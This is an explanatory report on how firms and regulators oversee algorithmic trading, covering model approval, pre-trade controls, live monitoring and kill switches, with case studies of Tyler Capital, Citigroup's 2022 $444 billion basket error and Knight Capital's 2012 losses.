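Min and Borch's study is part of a larger project at Copenhagen Business School. Between 2017 and 2020, the project's researchers conducted 189 interviews at 141 institutions. Most of the interviews were at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. The researchers also visited Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that trades mainly futures on the Chicago exchange CME. Its machine-learning system derives its own trading strategies from data. Staff check the data it learns from, monitor its orders and its connections to the exchange, and write reports on anything unusual.

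In February 2017 a ship's dragging anchor cut both of the transatlantic cables that linked London to the firm's server near Chicago. The server went on trading, but staff in London could no longer monitor it at full speed. The head of trading switched to a slower monitoring tool from the exchange, consulted engineers and outside suppliers, decided that the slower tool wasn't good enough, and shut the system down. This took almost 30 minutes. The staff knew of no problem with any of the trades, but stopped the system because they could no longer monitor it properly. Afterwards they checked every order against the exchange's records.

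Tyler Capital is not typical. Min and Borch thought it had gone further than most firms in managing these risks, and it agreed to be named, which a careless firm would have been less likely to do. But they found some of the same habits at other firms, which routinely tested strategies on past data and increased the amounts at stake only gradually.

Other fieldworkers found people who knew less about what they were working with. *Why would you buy an electric car on Jetski Friday* (2021) reports on four weeks spent beside seven options market makers at a US firm, and describes a weakened connection between many people in finance and the markets they work in. In *Organizational Ignorance*, Lange (2016) studied what people in high-frequency trading firms don't know. *On studying algorithms ethnographically*, which she later wrote with two colleagues, describes trading algorithms as "objects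 of ignorance" because both practitioners and visiting researchers find them hard to understand.

How well people can understand an algorithm depends partly on who wrote its trading rules. With older algorithms, a person devised the strategy and a programmer coded it, so somebody could in principle explain each trade. In *Machine Learning, Knowledge Risk, and Principal-agent Problems in Automated Trading*, Borch used 213 interviews to compare these algorithms with machine-learning systems. He found that with some machine-learning systems, people lacked insight into how and why the system had produced its trading rules. The risks from gaps in people's knowledge also differed between the two kinds of system, particularly when market conditions changed dramatically. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, followed one firm as it tried to explain the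 predictions of its own neural network, a type of model whose calculations are spread over a great many numerical weights.

Some managers refuse to approve models that nobody can explain. Hansen and Borch (2021), in *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance*, interviewed a developer at a large British hedge fund whose team had built its best model yet. The model had performed well on ten years of past data, but senior management rejected it because the developers could not say where its predictions came from. The developer thought this was a shame. A quantitative analyst at a US fund defended the same kind of caution, saying it is very risky to run a model without knowing how it will react under stress.

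This approval had real force, since the fund gave up a model that might have made a lot of money. It also depended on managers who were willing to reject a model despite good results. Other firms have committed entirely to complex models, so whether an unexplained algorithm gets to trade depends on which firm built it.

### What testing cannot reveal

Approving a program has advantages over approving each of its orders. A person reviewing a single order to buy 100 shares can't tell that the program has already sent 400 just like it. A simulation can show the whole sequence, and can test the program in more market crashes in an afternoon than a reviewer would see in a career. When a developer corrects a mistake, the correction applies to every later order. Even ignoring its speed, testing the program is probably the better check for ordinary trading in familiar conditions.

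Testing works less well where the market differs from the test. The purchase of 10,000 shares in the first section raised the lowest offer by six cents. A simulation that replays the records of that day without the purchase will show the old price throughout, because the sellers in the recording can't respond to an order that nobody sent. Developers can add an estimate of the effect, but the result then depends on how accurate the estimate is. A pilot with 100 shares won't show the effect either, since an order that small hardly moves the price.

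Other firms' algorithms are harder still to simulate, because their code is secret. Suppose two firms each have a program that sells when its losses reach a set level, and each program passes its own firm's test. In the market, the first program's selling lowers the price until the second program sells too, which lowers it further. Min and Borch argue that precautions like these, though sensible for each firm, can make the whole market less stable. Neither firm's testers would find the problem before approval unless they guessed what the other firm's program would do.

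Even a long test can miss rare failures. Ten years of data, as in the hedge fund's test, cover about 2,500 trading days. If a model has the same small chance, p, of going badly wrong each day, its chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^2,500, which is 5% when p is about 0.12%. So a perfect record rules out, with 95% confidence, only models that fail more often than about once in three years. This also assumes that the next ten years will resemble the last ten.

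A good record may also be luck. If developers test 1,000 worthless strategies on the same data and keep those whose results would occur by luck only one time in twenty, they will keep about 50. Machine-learning models are especially prone to this kind of error, called overfitting, in which a model treats random noise in its training data as a pattern. Developers usually guard against it by testing the model on data it hasn't seen, but this works less well if they keep reusing the same test data. Of the 45 machine-learning practitioners in Hansen and Borch's study, 12 brought up overfitting. The error is harder to detect when nobody can follow the model's reasoning, which is a better argument for the hedge fund's refusal than a general dislike of black boxes.

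Tests also cover only the failures that someone has imagined, and this was true even of a 2018 exercise at Tyler Capital that was much more demanding than a routine test. The firm hired a US law firm to help it rehearse a catastrophe and the questions a regulator would ask afterward. In the scenario, several failures combined so that the system's strategies built up huge positions and set off a panic while monitoring was faulty. This could happen only after staff loosened some of the system's controls. The lawyers concluded that the normal protections were extremely strong, but Tyler Capital still tightened some of its monitoring.

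A firm can approve a program and still install it incorrectly. In 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a faulty installation activated old, unused code on its live systems.

A running algorithm may no longer be the one that someone approved. ESMA warned that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a firm reviews any change that raises an algorithm's maximum position by 5% or more. Twenty successive increases of 4% would more than double that maximum without a review. A firm can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one it fully tested, rather than with the previous version.

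Machine learning makes such changes routine. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a model, but a firm that retrains nightly would then have to retest nightly, leaving no time for a committee to study the results before the market opened. In practice, people would approve the retraining method, and automated tests would determine whether each new version was fit to trade.

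## Automatic limits on every order

A program can pass every test and still send a bad order, and a person can type one. Firms therefore run automatic checks, called pre-trade controls, on each order before it goes to an exchange. These controls compare the order with limits that people chose in advance and block it if it breaks one, regardless of the strategy behind it.

### One order and six checks

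Suppose a US broker's customer sends an order to buy 20,000 shares at $50.00, worth $1 million, just after the shares traded at $50.02. The broker's computer applies its checks one after another and rejects the order at the first failure. The limits below are invented, but the checks are typical.

| Check | Limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Customer may trade this share | Allowed | Pass |
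| Price | Within 5% of the last trade | $50.00 | Pass |
| Size | 50,000 shares and $2 million | 20,000 shares, $1 million | Pass |
| Duplicates | Five identical orders a second | First of its kind | Pass |
| Message rate | 200 messages a second | 40th message | Pass |
| Credit | $10 million in total | $10.5 million | Reject |

The price check, or price collar, catches mistakes that a limit on value would miss. When the SEC introduced Rule 15c3-5, it gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000. Size limits have to cover both the number of shares and their total value, because 50,000 shares of one company might cost $50,000 and 50,000 shares of another might cost $25 million.

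The duplicate and message-rate checks apply to a series of orders. If a fault makes a program send the same order for 100 shares thousands of times, each order will pass the price and size checks. The message-rate limit also counts changes and cancellations, so a program that keeps moving its quotes can reach it without trading.

EU and UK firms must also have an execution throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has run and switches the system off at a set number. The system stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

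Exchanges repeat some of these checks. The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires them to have their own price collars and limits on value and volume for each security. But an exchange doesn't know how much a customer can afford to lose or what the customer has bought elsewhere, so its checks can't replace the credit check.

### Counting orders that have not traded yet

The order failed the credit check because it would bring the customer's total to $10.5 million, over the $10 million limit. The customer already held $7 million of shares and had another $2.5 million in open orders, which had not yet traded, and the new order was for $1 million. A check that counted only the shares already held would get a total of $8 million and pass the order. If all the orders then traded, the customer would be $500,000 over the limit.

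The difference is much larger if a program malfunctions and sends fifty $1 million orders before the first trade report comes back. A check that counts only positions would calculate $8 million each time and pass all fifty, so the position could reach $59.5 million. A check that also counts open orders would reject every one.

In 2010, one commenter asked the SEC to let brokers measure exposure by completed trades. The SEC refused, because a fast program can build up a large exposure before anyone adds up its trades. Brokers have to measure exposure as orders are entered, and RTS 6 has a similar requirement.

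If a strategy's orders rarely trade, the SEC lets the broker discount open orders by how likely they are to trade, as long as it keeps checking the model behind the discount. If only a fifth of this customer's orders usually trade, the broker could count the $3.5 million of open and new orders as $0.7 million. The total would then be $7.7 million, and the order would pass. But if prices suddenly fell, sellers might fill all the buy orders at once, leaving the customer with the full $10.5 million.

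A broker can also divide a credit limit between exchanges. In another of the SEC's examples, a broker splits a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges. The total can never exceed $1 million, and the check at each exchange doesn't have to wait for information from the others. However, the broker can't move unused credit between exchanges, so a $300,000 order on one of them would fail even if the customer had no other orders.

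### Who controls the checks

Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers that trade directly on US securities markets or give customers access to them. Paragraph (b), in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires a documented system of controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. Paragraph (c) requires financial controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or repetition. It also requires regulatory controls that block orders that would break rules that apply before an order is entered, such as a trading halt. These controls must also keep unauthorised people out of the trading systems and send surveillance staff immediate reports of trades.

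The broker must stop a bad order before it reaches the exchange. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) rejected a method called "chase and cancel", in which a broker sends the order and then immediately tries to cancel it, because the order could trade before it is canceled.

The staff allowed manual checks in one case, when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it in person, like the broker in 1970. If any electronic system is involved before the trade, the checks have to be automatic.

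Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges unfiltered, or relied on the customers' own checks. Now the broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It may use software from an independent vendor, but only its own staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer that set its own limits would be policing itself. A broker may hand some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, but it can't hand over the financial ones.

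Article 15 of RTS 6 requires firms to apply price collars and to limit the value and volume of orders and the number of messages. Firms must also set market and credit risk limits and block orders that risk breaching them. Elsewhere, RTS 6 requires firms to separate trading desks from risk control.

Article 15 also allows a firm to send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk department must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The rules therefore still require people to review these few orders individually before they reach the market, which would be impractical for the rest.

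### Choosing the limits

None of these rules sets a figure in dollars or euros. SEC staff leave the credit limit to the broker's "reasonable business judgment", but the broker must be ready to explain why it chose that limit and how it keeps it up to date. Under RTS 6, a firm has to consider factors including its capital, strategy, experience and tolerance for risk, and adjust its limits as prices and liquidity change.

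A tighter limit catches more errors but also blocks more good orders. Suppose a firm sends 10 million orders a day and makes one serious mistake a month. If a limit wrongly stops one good order in 100,000, staff will deal with 100 false alarms a day, or about 2,000 for every real mistake. A looser limit that stops one good order in a million would cut the false alarms to about 200 per mistake, but it might miss the mistake.

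Blocking a legitimate order can do harm too. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup's London arm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff at first saw only the rejected purchase, so they split it in two and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

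Checks for duplicate orders are especially hard to set because the execution algorithm from the first section might send a hundred nearly identical orders on purpose. One commenter asked the SEC to drop the requirement or at least let brokers judge duplicates by their customers' usual activity. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider each customer's trading patterns.

US brokers can change a limit during the day. They can raise it after a customer has reached it if the circumstances justify this and they record the reason. The SEC expects them to review limits continuously rather than wait for the annual review of their controls. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) treats a change to a threshold as a material change to the algorithm or system, so firms should consider retesting.

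The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and the largest investment firms, examined these controls at Citigroup's London arm in its *Final Notice* (2024). The PRA found that Citigroup reviewed the thresholds for its main electronic trading controls once a year, and whoever was responsible for a threshold had to justify it. But the 2021 review did not catch a limit that the firm had recorded incorrectly, and some controls were missing from the inventory.

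Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders changed the maximum size in a system for quoting prices to clients about 985 times, or roughly three times per trading day. Thirty-one of these changes raised the maximum. The firm's policy required a committee to approve such changes, but the traders didn't know that.

Staff have a stronger incentive to loosen limits than to tighten them, because a limit that is too tight interrupts people every day, while one that is too loose causes no trouble until someone makes a large mistake. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share if its price moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic was causing large price swings, staff raised this to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed the figure for more than two years.

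A control can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them, but a software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one company's shares. The missing check triggered no alarm, and the exchange, rather than Citigroup, noticed the problem. By the time staff stopped the router, it had generated 1,066,493 orders.

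### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader on a London desk that handled many of Citigroup's index trades wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the basket directly into the order system. The screen had one box for the basket's value and another for its quantity, in units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity box. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the system created 349 sell orders worth $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

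The trader did check the size. One field normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down. The system used −1 as the price of the index, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the right amount. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 from hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest came from soft blocks, which a trader can override. The window offered "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings", and the trader chose the second without reading the whole list. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A second window gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

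The orders went to Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which rejected seven because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. An algorithm began selling the rest in small pieces scheduled throughout the day. While it was selling, four automatic controls suspended most of the orders.

| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
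| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the algorithmic system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. The staff monitoring the algorithms were covering for colleagues on leave. They did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but telephoned other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. That team raised the problem by email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had dealt with it.

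The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07, found the mistake, and after several attempts cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. Citigroup lost $48 million, and in May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both regulators reduced their fines by 30% because Citigroup settled early.

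The hard blocks let so much through because one limit was too high and others were missing. The hard limit on a single order was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average of roughly $166,000 per order in the intended basket. London had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket, although Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013. The New York limit was $4 billion in 2022 and would have stopped the entire basket if it had applied in London.

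Another hard limit, which blocked any order larger than 95% of the number of shares normally traded in a day, would also have worked, but the London desk applied it only to orders that went to the market without passing through the algorithms. Citigroup missed a chance to find these gaps because it had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them.

### Asking a trader to confirm

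The list of warnings was badly designed. Reading all 711 would have taken almost two hours at ten seconds per warning, across 40 screens. The most useful warning was at the bottom, and was meant for a basket over the soft limit of $100 million. Market data was missing, so it showed only that the system could not find the basket's total value.

A better layout might not have been enough, because the trader also accepted the second window, which showed a single total of $196 billion. The trader had just seen the expected figure of 58 million on the main screen, so the warning may have looked like another technical problem.

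In November 2020, a trader on this desk clicked past a price-limit warning that turned out to be important. The trader said the same window appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. The firm suffered only a minor loss that time, but the episode suggests that traders had become used to closing the window.

Confirmation also relies on the person least likely to spot the mistake. The trader already believed that the basket was worth $58 million. A colleague who hadn't entered the order would probably have questioned a sale of $196 billion. RTS 6 requires a firm to involve other people before it releases a blocked order, but Citigroup's system let the trader override the soft blocks alone.

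One disaster can't show how often soft blocks fail, because no regulator publishes a notice when a trader reads a warning and cancels a mistaken order. Citigroup's own records would not have settled the question either, because its auditors found in 2020 that managers were not monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Soft blocks may well catch many smaller errors, and they are useful for orders that are unusual but might be right, such as a large sale for a new client. But nobody on the desk could have had a good reason to sell $444 billion of shares, so the firm gained nothing by letting a trader approve $196 billion of that order.

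The 2022 crash in Nordic share prices prompted ESMA and national regulators to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. ESMA reported that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust.

Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had cut its hard limit on a single order to $250 million and added a hard limit of $4 billion on a whole basket. It also extended its limit based on daily trading volume to orders sent through the algorithms, and lowered the price control from 15% back to 5%. These changes would have stopped the $444 billion basket, but an ordinary typing error could still get past the new dollar limits. If a trader typed an extra zero and entered $580 million instead of $58 million, the basket would be far below $4 billion and its orders would average less than $2 million each, so the firm would again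 depend on the trader to heed a soft warning.

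## Live monitoring and kill switches

Once an algorithm's orders have passed the automatic checks, people at the firm monitor totals, such as the position, the profit or loss and the number of orders per second, rather than single orders. They decide whether to let the program keep running.

### What a monitor sees

Suppose the London firm's market-making program, which quotes prices in 200 UK shares, is running normally at 10:00, but by 10:01 the monitor's screen has changed. The figures are invented.

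| | 10:00 | 10:01 | Alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net position | £2.1 million | £9.4 million | £8 million |
| Profit today | £14,000 | −£31,000 | −£100,000 |
| Orders per second | 430 | 440 | 1,000 |
| Trades per minute | 60 | 390 | 300 |

The position and the number of trades have both set off alerts. The order rate has hardly moved, so a limit on messages would not have caught the change. Perhaps the program is bidding too much and other traders are selling to it as fast as they can. Or a pension fund may be selling shares across the whole market, in which case the program is buying as designed and will sell the shares later. The figures fit both explanations, so the monitor has to check prices elsewhere, the firm's other programs and perhaps the news to tell which is right.

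RTS 6, the European Commission's regulation, requires the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk team to monitor its trading in real time whenever the firm is sending orders. The trader knows how the algorithm should behave but also has a reason to keep it running. The risk team does not report to the trader and can challenge them. The firm may hire an outside company to do the risk team's monitoring.

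RTS 6 requires the monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the event, but it sets no fixed deadline for the people who respond. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible", if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. If the person monitoring takes a minute to decide, a program that sends 10 million orders a day sends another 25,600.

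Regulators, exchanges and the firms that guarantee the trades must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. The trading firm has to test its contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. These rules would not have solved Citigroup's problem in 2022, when staff were at their desks but did not act on 284 alerts.

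### Checking the firm's own records

The totals on the screen are only as accurate as the firm's records. Suppose a program buys 1,000 shares but a software fault loses the exchange's confirmation. The firm's records show no purchase, so the program sends the order again. If this happens ten times, the firm owns 10,000 shares but the screen still shows none.

To catch this, firms use a drop copy, a separate report of their trades that the exchange sends as close to real time as possible. A computer compares it with the firm's own list and raises an alert if they differ. RTS 6 requires firms to make this comparison in real time wherever the exchange or broker supplies the information in real time.

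The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which drew on more than 30 interviews with trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors, reported that some exchanges sent drop copies within microseconds and others within hours or at the end of the day. The use of drop copies later became common. When the Futures Industry Association (FIA), the industry's trade body, surveyed its trading-firm members for the US futures regulator, all those that replied were using drop copies in some form or considering it, Markets Media reported. But the contents and delivery of the reports still vary between exchanges, according to FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024).

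Checking a drop copy against a firm's own records reveals only differences between the two. If a faulty program makes 10,000 bad trades and records every one correctly, the records match. Each exchange also reports only its own trades, so a firm has to add up the reports from all of them to know its total exposure. The Chicago Fed found that some trading firms and brokers could not do this. When a firm used several brokers, no single broker could see the firm's total exposure.

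### A kill switch from trigger to restart

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its open orders immediately on every market it uses. Exchanges also offer their own kill switches, and the Chicago exchange group CME describes its switch in enough detail to show how it works.

To use a kill switch, an authorised person first chooses what to stop. At CME, this can be a single connection, a whole trading firm, or every firm whose trades a particular clearing firm guarantees. FIA recommends that exchanges register the people allowed to use the switch and that the system warn them of the consequences before they confirm.

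The exchange then blocks new orders, which takes less than one second according to CME Group's *Kill Switch*. Without the block, a faulty program could replace its orders as fast as the exchange cancelled them.

Cancelling open orders can take longer than blocking new ones, and an order can still trade until the exchange cancels it. Trades that have already happened stand. CME's switch does not cancel orders in a market that is closed or within 30 seconds of opening, so an order left over from an earlier session could trade later. It also does not cancel mass quotes, in which a market maker updates many prices with a single message, so the firm needs another way to withdraw those.

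Next, the firm has to confirm that the orders are gone. CME sends a report for each order it cancels. If a report is missing, the firm cannot send a status request or an ordinary cancellation, because CME Group's *Message Impact* lists both among the messages that the switch blocks. Staff have to contact the exchange's control desk instead.

After a kill switch stops a firm's trading, the firm still has its positions. Some kill switches let through orders that reduce risk and block those that increase it, but CME's blocks all new orders. The firm can hedge through another connection if it stopped only the faulty one; otherwise it has to use a different exchange or wait. RTS 6 requires firms to plan for this and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. They must review and test the plan every year.

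Restarting trading should require a deliberate decision. In *Algorithm approval process*, the UK's PRA expects trading to stay off until a person intervenes. US exchange rules can be looser. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, a block on the Cboe Futures Exchange ends when someone contacts the trade desk or when the system restarts for the next trading segment, whichever comes first. A faulty program that the firm had not switched off could therefore start trading again in the next segment.

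Staff also need to know what went wrong before they restart. One firm in the Chicago Fed's study corrected the code after a runaway algorithm, but introduced a bug that caused a second runaway algorithm.

### Who holds a switch

In March 2012, FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* advised brokers to have a kill switch. After Knight Capital's losses that August, the head of the SEC told US exchanges to offer them too, according to a news report republished by the campaign group Better Markets. A trading firm's orders may now be subject to three kill switches.

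| Holder | What it can stop | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | One algorithm, or all its trading everywhere | Whether its own records are wrong |
| Broker or clearing firm | The customer's orders that it handles or guarantees | What the customer does through other brokers |
| Exchange | Any firm's orders on that exchange | The firm's intentions and its trades elsewhere |

Under the rules in CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, a trading firm and its clearing firm can each stop the trading firm's connection independently. The trading firm can see that its clearing firm has stopped it but can't lift the block, and if both have stopped the same connection, both have to release it. This matters because the trader who is losing money may be the most eager to resume. One gap is that when a firm uses different clearing firms for two of CME's exchanges, a block by one clearing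 firm leaves the trading firm free to trade on the other exchange.

Exchanges have the most trouble knowing when to act. Critics quoted by Markets Media doubted that an exchange could tell a runaway algorithm from a firm with many orders to send. One exchange told the Chicago Fed's researchers that it could detect an errant algorithm that moved the price a lot, but not one that built up a position slowly.

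### Switches that trip by themselves

The kill switch that Nasdaq described in a 2020 guide triggers automatically. The firm sets a limit on the total value of its trades for the day, or of its trades and open orders together. Nasdaq emails the firm as the total passes 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. If the total exceeds the limit, Nasdaq closes the firm's connections and cancels its open orders, and the firm has to telephone to resume trading.

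Suppose the limit is $1 billion and a program starts the day by trading $10 million of shares a second. The first email goes out after 50 seconds, the last after 95, and the switch trips after 100. Someone who stops the program within 30 seconds of the first email prevents at least $200 million of trades. If that person is away from the screen for two minutes, the switch will already have stopped the program.

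The drawback is that the switch measures how much a firm trades rather than how much risk it holds. A market maker that buys $500 million of shares and sells them all again has used up its $1 billion limit, even though it now holds none of them. So it must set its limit above the turnover of its busiest days. If that limit is $3 billion, an algorithm that malfunctions in the first minute of trading could trade $3 billion of shares before the switch trips. Nasdaq lets firms reduce this problem by starting with a low limit and raising it during the day. A firm can also stop its own trading by lowering the limit below its current total.

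Nasdaq calls its kill switch a "best efforts" process that works after trades have happened. It does not count or cancel orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges, and each of Nasdaq's three US share exchanges keeps a separate total. The switch is a backstop for the checks on each order and can't replace them.

With cancel-on-disconnect, the exchange tries to cancel all the open orders from a connection when a firm loses that connection. Otherwise, a market maker's quotes would stay in the order book while it had no way to update them, and faster traders could trade against them at outdated prices. If the firm's whole network has failed, cancel-on-disconnect may be the only automatic way to remove its orders.

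Cancel-on-disconnect can also increase risk. Suppose a firm has bought shares and placed an order to sell them at a set price. If a brief network fault leads the exchange to cancel that order, the firm still owns the shares. FIA therefore thinks each firm should choose whether to use the function. CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)* warns that if CME itself disconnects a firm for disruptive behaviour, the firm's open orders stay active unless it has turned on cancel-on-disconnect. Someone then has to cancel them by kill switch, through a separate order-management tool or by telephone.

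### Little public evidence on use

Information on who has a kill switch is much easier to find than information on how often the switches are used. FIA (2019) told a committee of the US futures regulator that its surveys between 2010 and 2018 had found kill switches widely available in US markets. Neither FIA nor the FCA's 2025 review gave the number of activations.

The Chicago Fed's interviews give some idea of how often firms might have needed a kill switch. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the firms trading on their own account and every exchange had experienced at least one errant algorithm. The sample was small, the answers cover no fixed period, and the study predates many of today's controls. Still, it suggests that such faults were ordinary in 2012 and that most never reached the news.

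CME's figure of less than a second describes its system and excludes the time people take to decide. The PRA expects firms to test their switches periodically, including their speed, FinanceFeeds reported, but the results are not public. Citigroup's trader took about three and a half minutes to go from noticing an unexpected position to cancelling the last orders. Tyler Capital took almost half an hour to shut down after it lost its normal monitoring. Two cases can't establish a typical time, but in both, people took far longer than the exchange's computer would have.

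### Why people hesitate

Stopping a healthy program can be expensive. If the monitor in the first example stops all trading at 10:01, the firm is left with £9.4 million of shares, and the program can no longer sell them gradually or hedge them by selling index futures, as it normally would. A 2% fall in the market would then cost the firm £188,000. If the program is faulty and keeps buying at the same rate, the position will reach about £82 million in ten minutes, and the same fall would cost more than £1.6 million.

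Kill switches can also hurt other investors. When a switch stops a market maker from trading, its quotes are withdrawn, and the next person to trade may get a worse price. Losing one firm rarely matters much in a heavily traded share, but if several stop at once during a sharp fall, sellers can be left without buyers. Industry experts were already warning in 2013 that the switches could backfire, according to *Kill switches may lead to systemic risk, expert warns*, an article on Risk.net.

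Waiting before using a kill switch can therefore be reasonable. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $200,000 and a real fault costs $10 million a minute, roughly the rate at which Knight Capital lost money in 2012. If p is the chance that an alert is real, stopping at once wastes $200,000 × (1 − p) on average, while investigating for a minute first costs $10 million × p. The two are equal when p is about 2%. With 200 false alarms for every real fault, p is about 0.5%, so it is better to investigate first. This assumes that one minute is enough to find out whether the fault is real, but it often isn't, and each further minute adds the same expected cost.

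The person on duty also has different incentives from the firm. Everyone can see what an unnecessary stop cost and who ordered it, whereas someone who spent five minutes making telephone calls first can say they were being careful.

Firms are meant to settle some of this beforehand by setting out authority in writing. RTS 6 requires a policy on using the kill switch, and in its 2018 guidance the PRA expects firms to assign ownership of it. The European Commission's *General Organisational Requirements*, another part of RTS 6, requires that compliance staff at all times have access to the switch or be able to contact someone who does. If an outside supplier provided the algorithm, ESMA expects the firm to be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

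The rules leave the wording of the policy to the firm. A useful policy might allow the risk team to stop any program that exceeds its position limit by 25%, without asking the trader or proving a fault. It might also require trading to stop after a set time without full monitoring, such as two minutes. Under that rule, Tyler Capital would have stopped much sooner. A vague policy would help less, because staff might first have to work out who should make the decision in an emergency. The FCA found that some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for their pre-trade and post-trade controls.

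FIA's advice could encourage delay. It calls the kill switch a last resort for when other actions have failed or aren't feasible, and suggests the switch might be redundant if orders are adequately checked at every level. Citigroup had checks at several levels and still sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. But FIA also recommends switches that can stop a single trading system, which make hesitation less likely because an unnecessary stop costs less. If it costs $20,000 instead of $200,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real fault is above 0.2%, rather than 2%. The monitor who faces 200 false alarms for every real fault, a chance of about 0.5%, should then stop the program first and investigate afterwards.

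## Knight Capital, 2012: forty-five minutes of human response

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker and market maker, watched the firm's computers build up billions of dollars of unwanted shares. The trading lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

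### Old code and a reused flag

The fault was in SMARS, Knight's order router, which split parent orders into child orders and sent them to the exchanges. The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg depended on a counter that added up the shares traded so far and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if it ran.

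This did no harm for seven years, because no order activated the code. Then the NYSE prepared to launch the Retail Liquidity Program, a scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code to handle these orders and marked them by reusing the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight planned to delete the old code at the same time, so that the flag would have only its new meaning.

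From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one of them. Knight didn't require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed. Seven servers now handled a flagged order as a retail order, while the same flag on the eighth started Power Peg.

If a flagged order was for 500 shares and the router bought 100 at a time, a working counter would stop it after five purchases. The eighth server, without a working counter, would keep buying until somebody intervened. Another part of Knight's systems registered that customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The 212 customer orders that set off the fault led to an average of about 19,000 trades each.

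Most of Knight's automatic checks came before the router, so they examined the 212 customer orders, which were fine. The router had a price collar that limited orders to within 9.5% of the best quote, but it didn't cover these orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. A size limit wouldn't have helped either, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares.

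The SEC pointed to a simpler check that Knight lacked, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the 500-share example, this check would have blocked the sixth child order without anyone having to decide in advance how big a position or loss was acceptable.

### Ninety-seven e-mails

The first sign of trouble came at 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when one of Knight's systems began sending automatic e-mails about retail orders the firm had received for early trading. The e-mails referred to the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of staff.

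Nobody acted on the messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the fault later that morning either, although they mentioned both the router and the old function.

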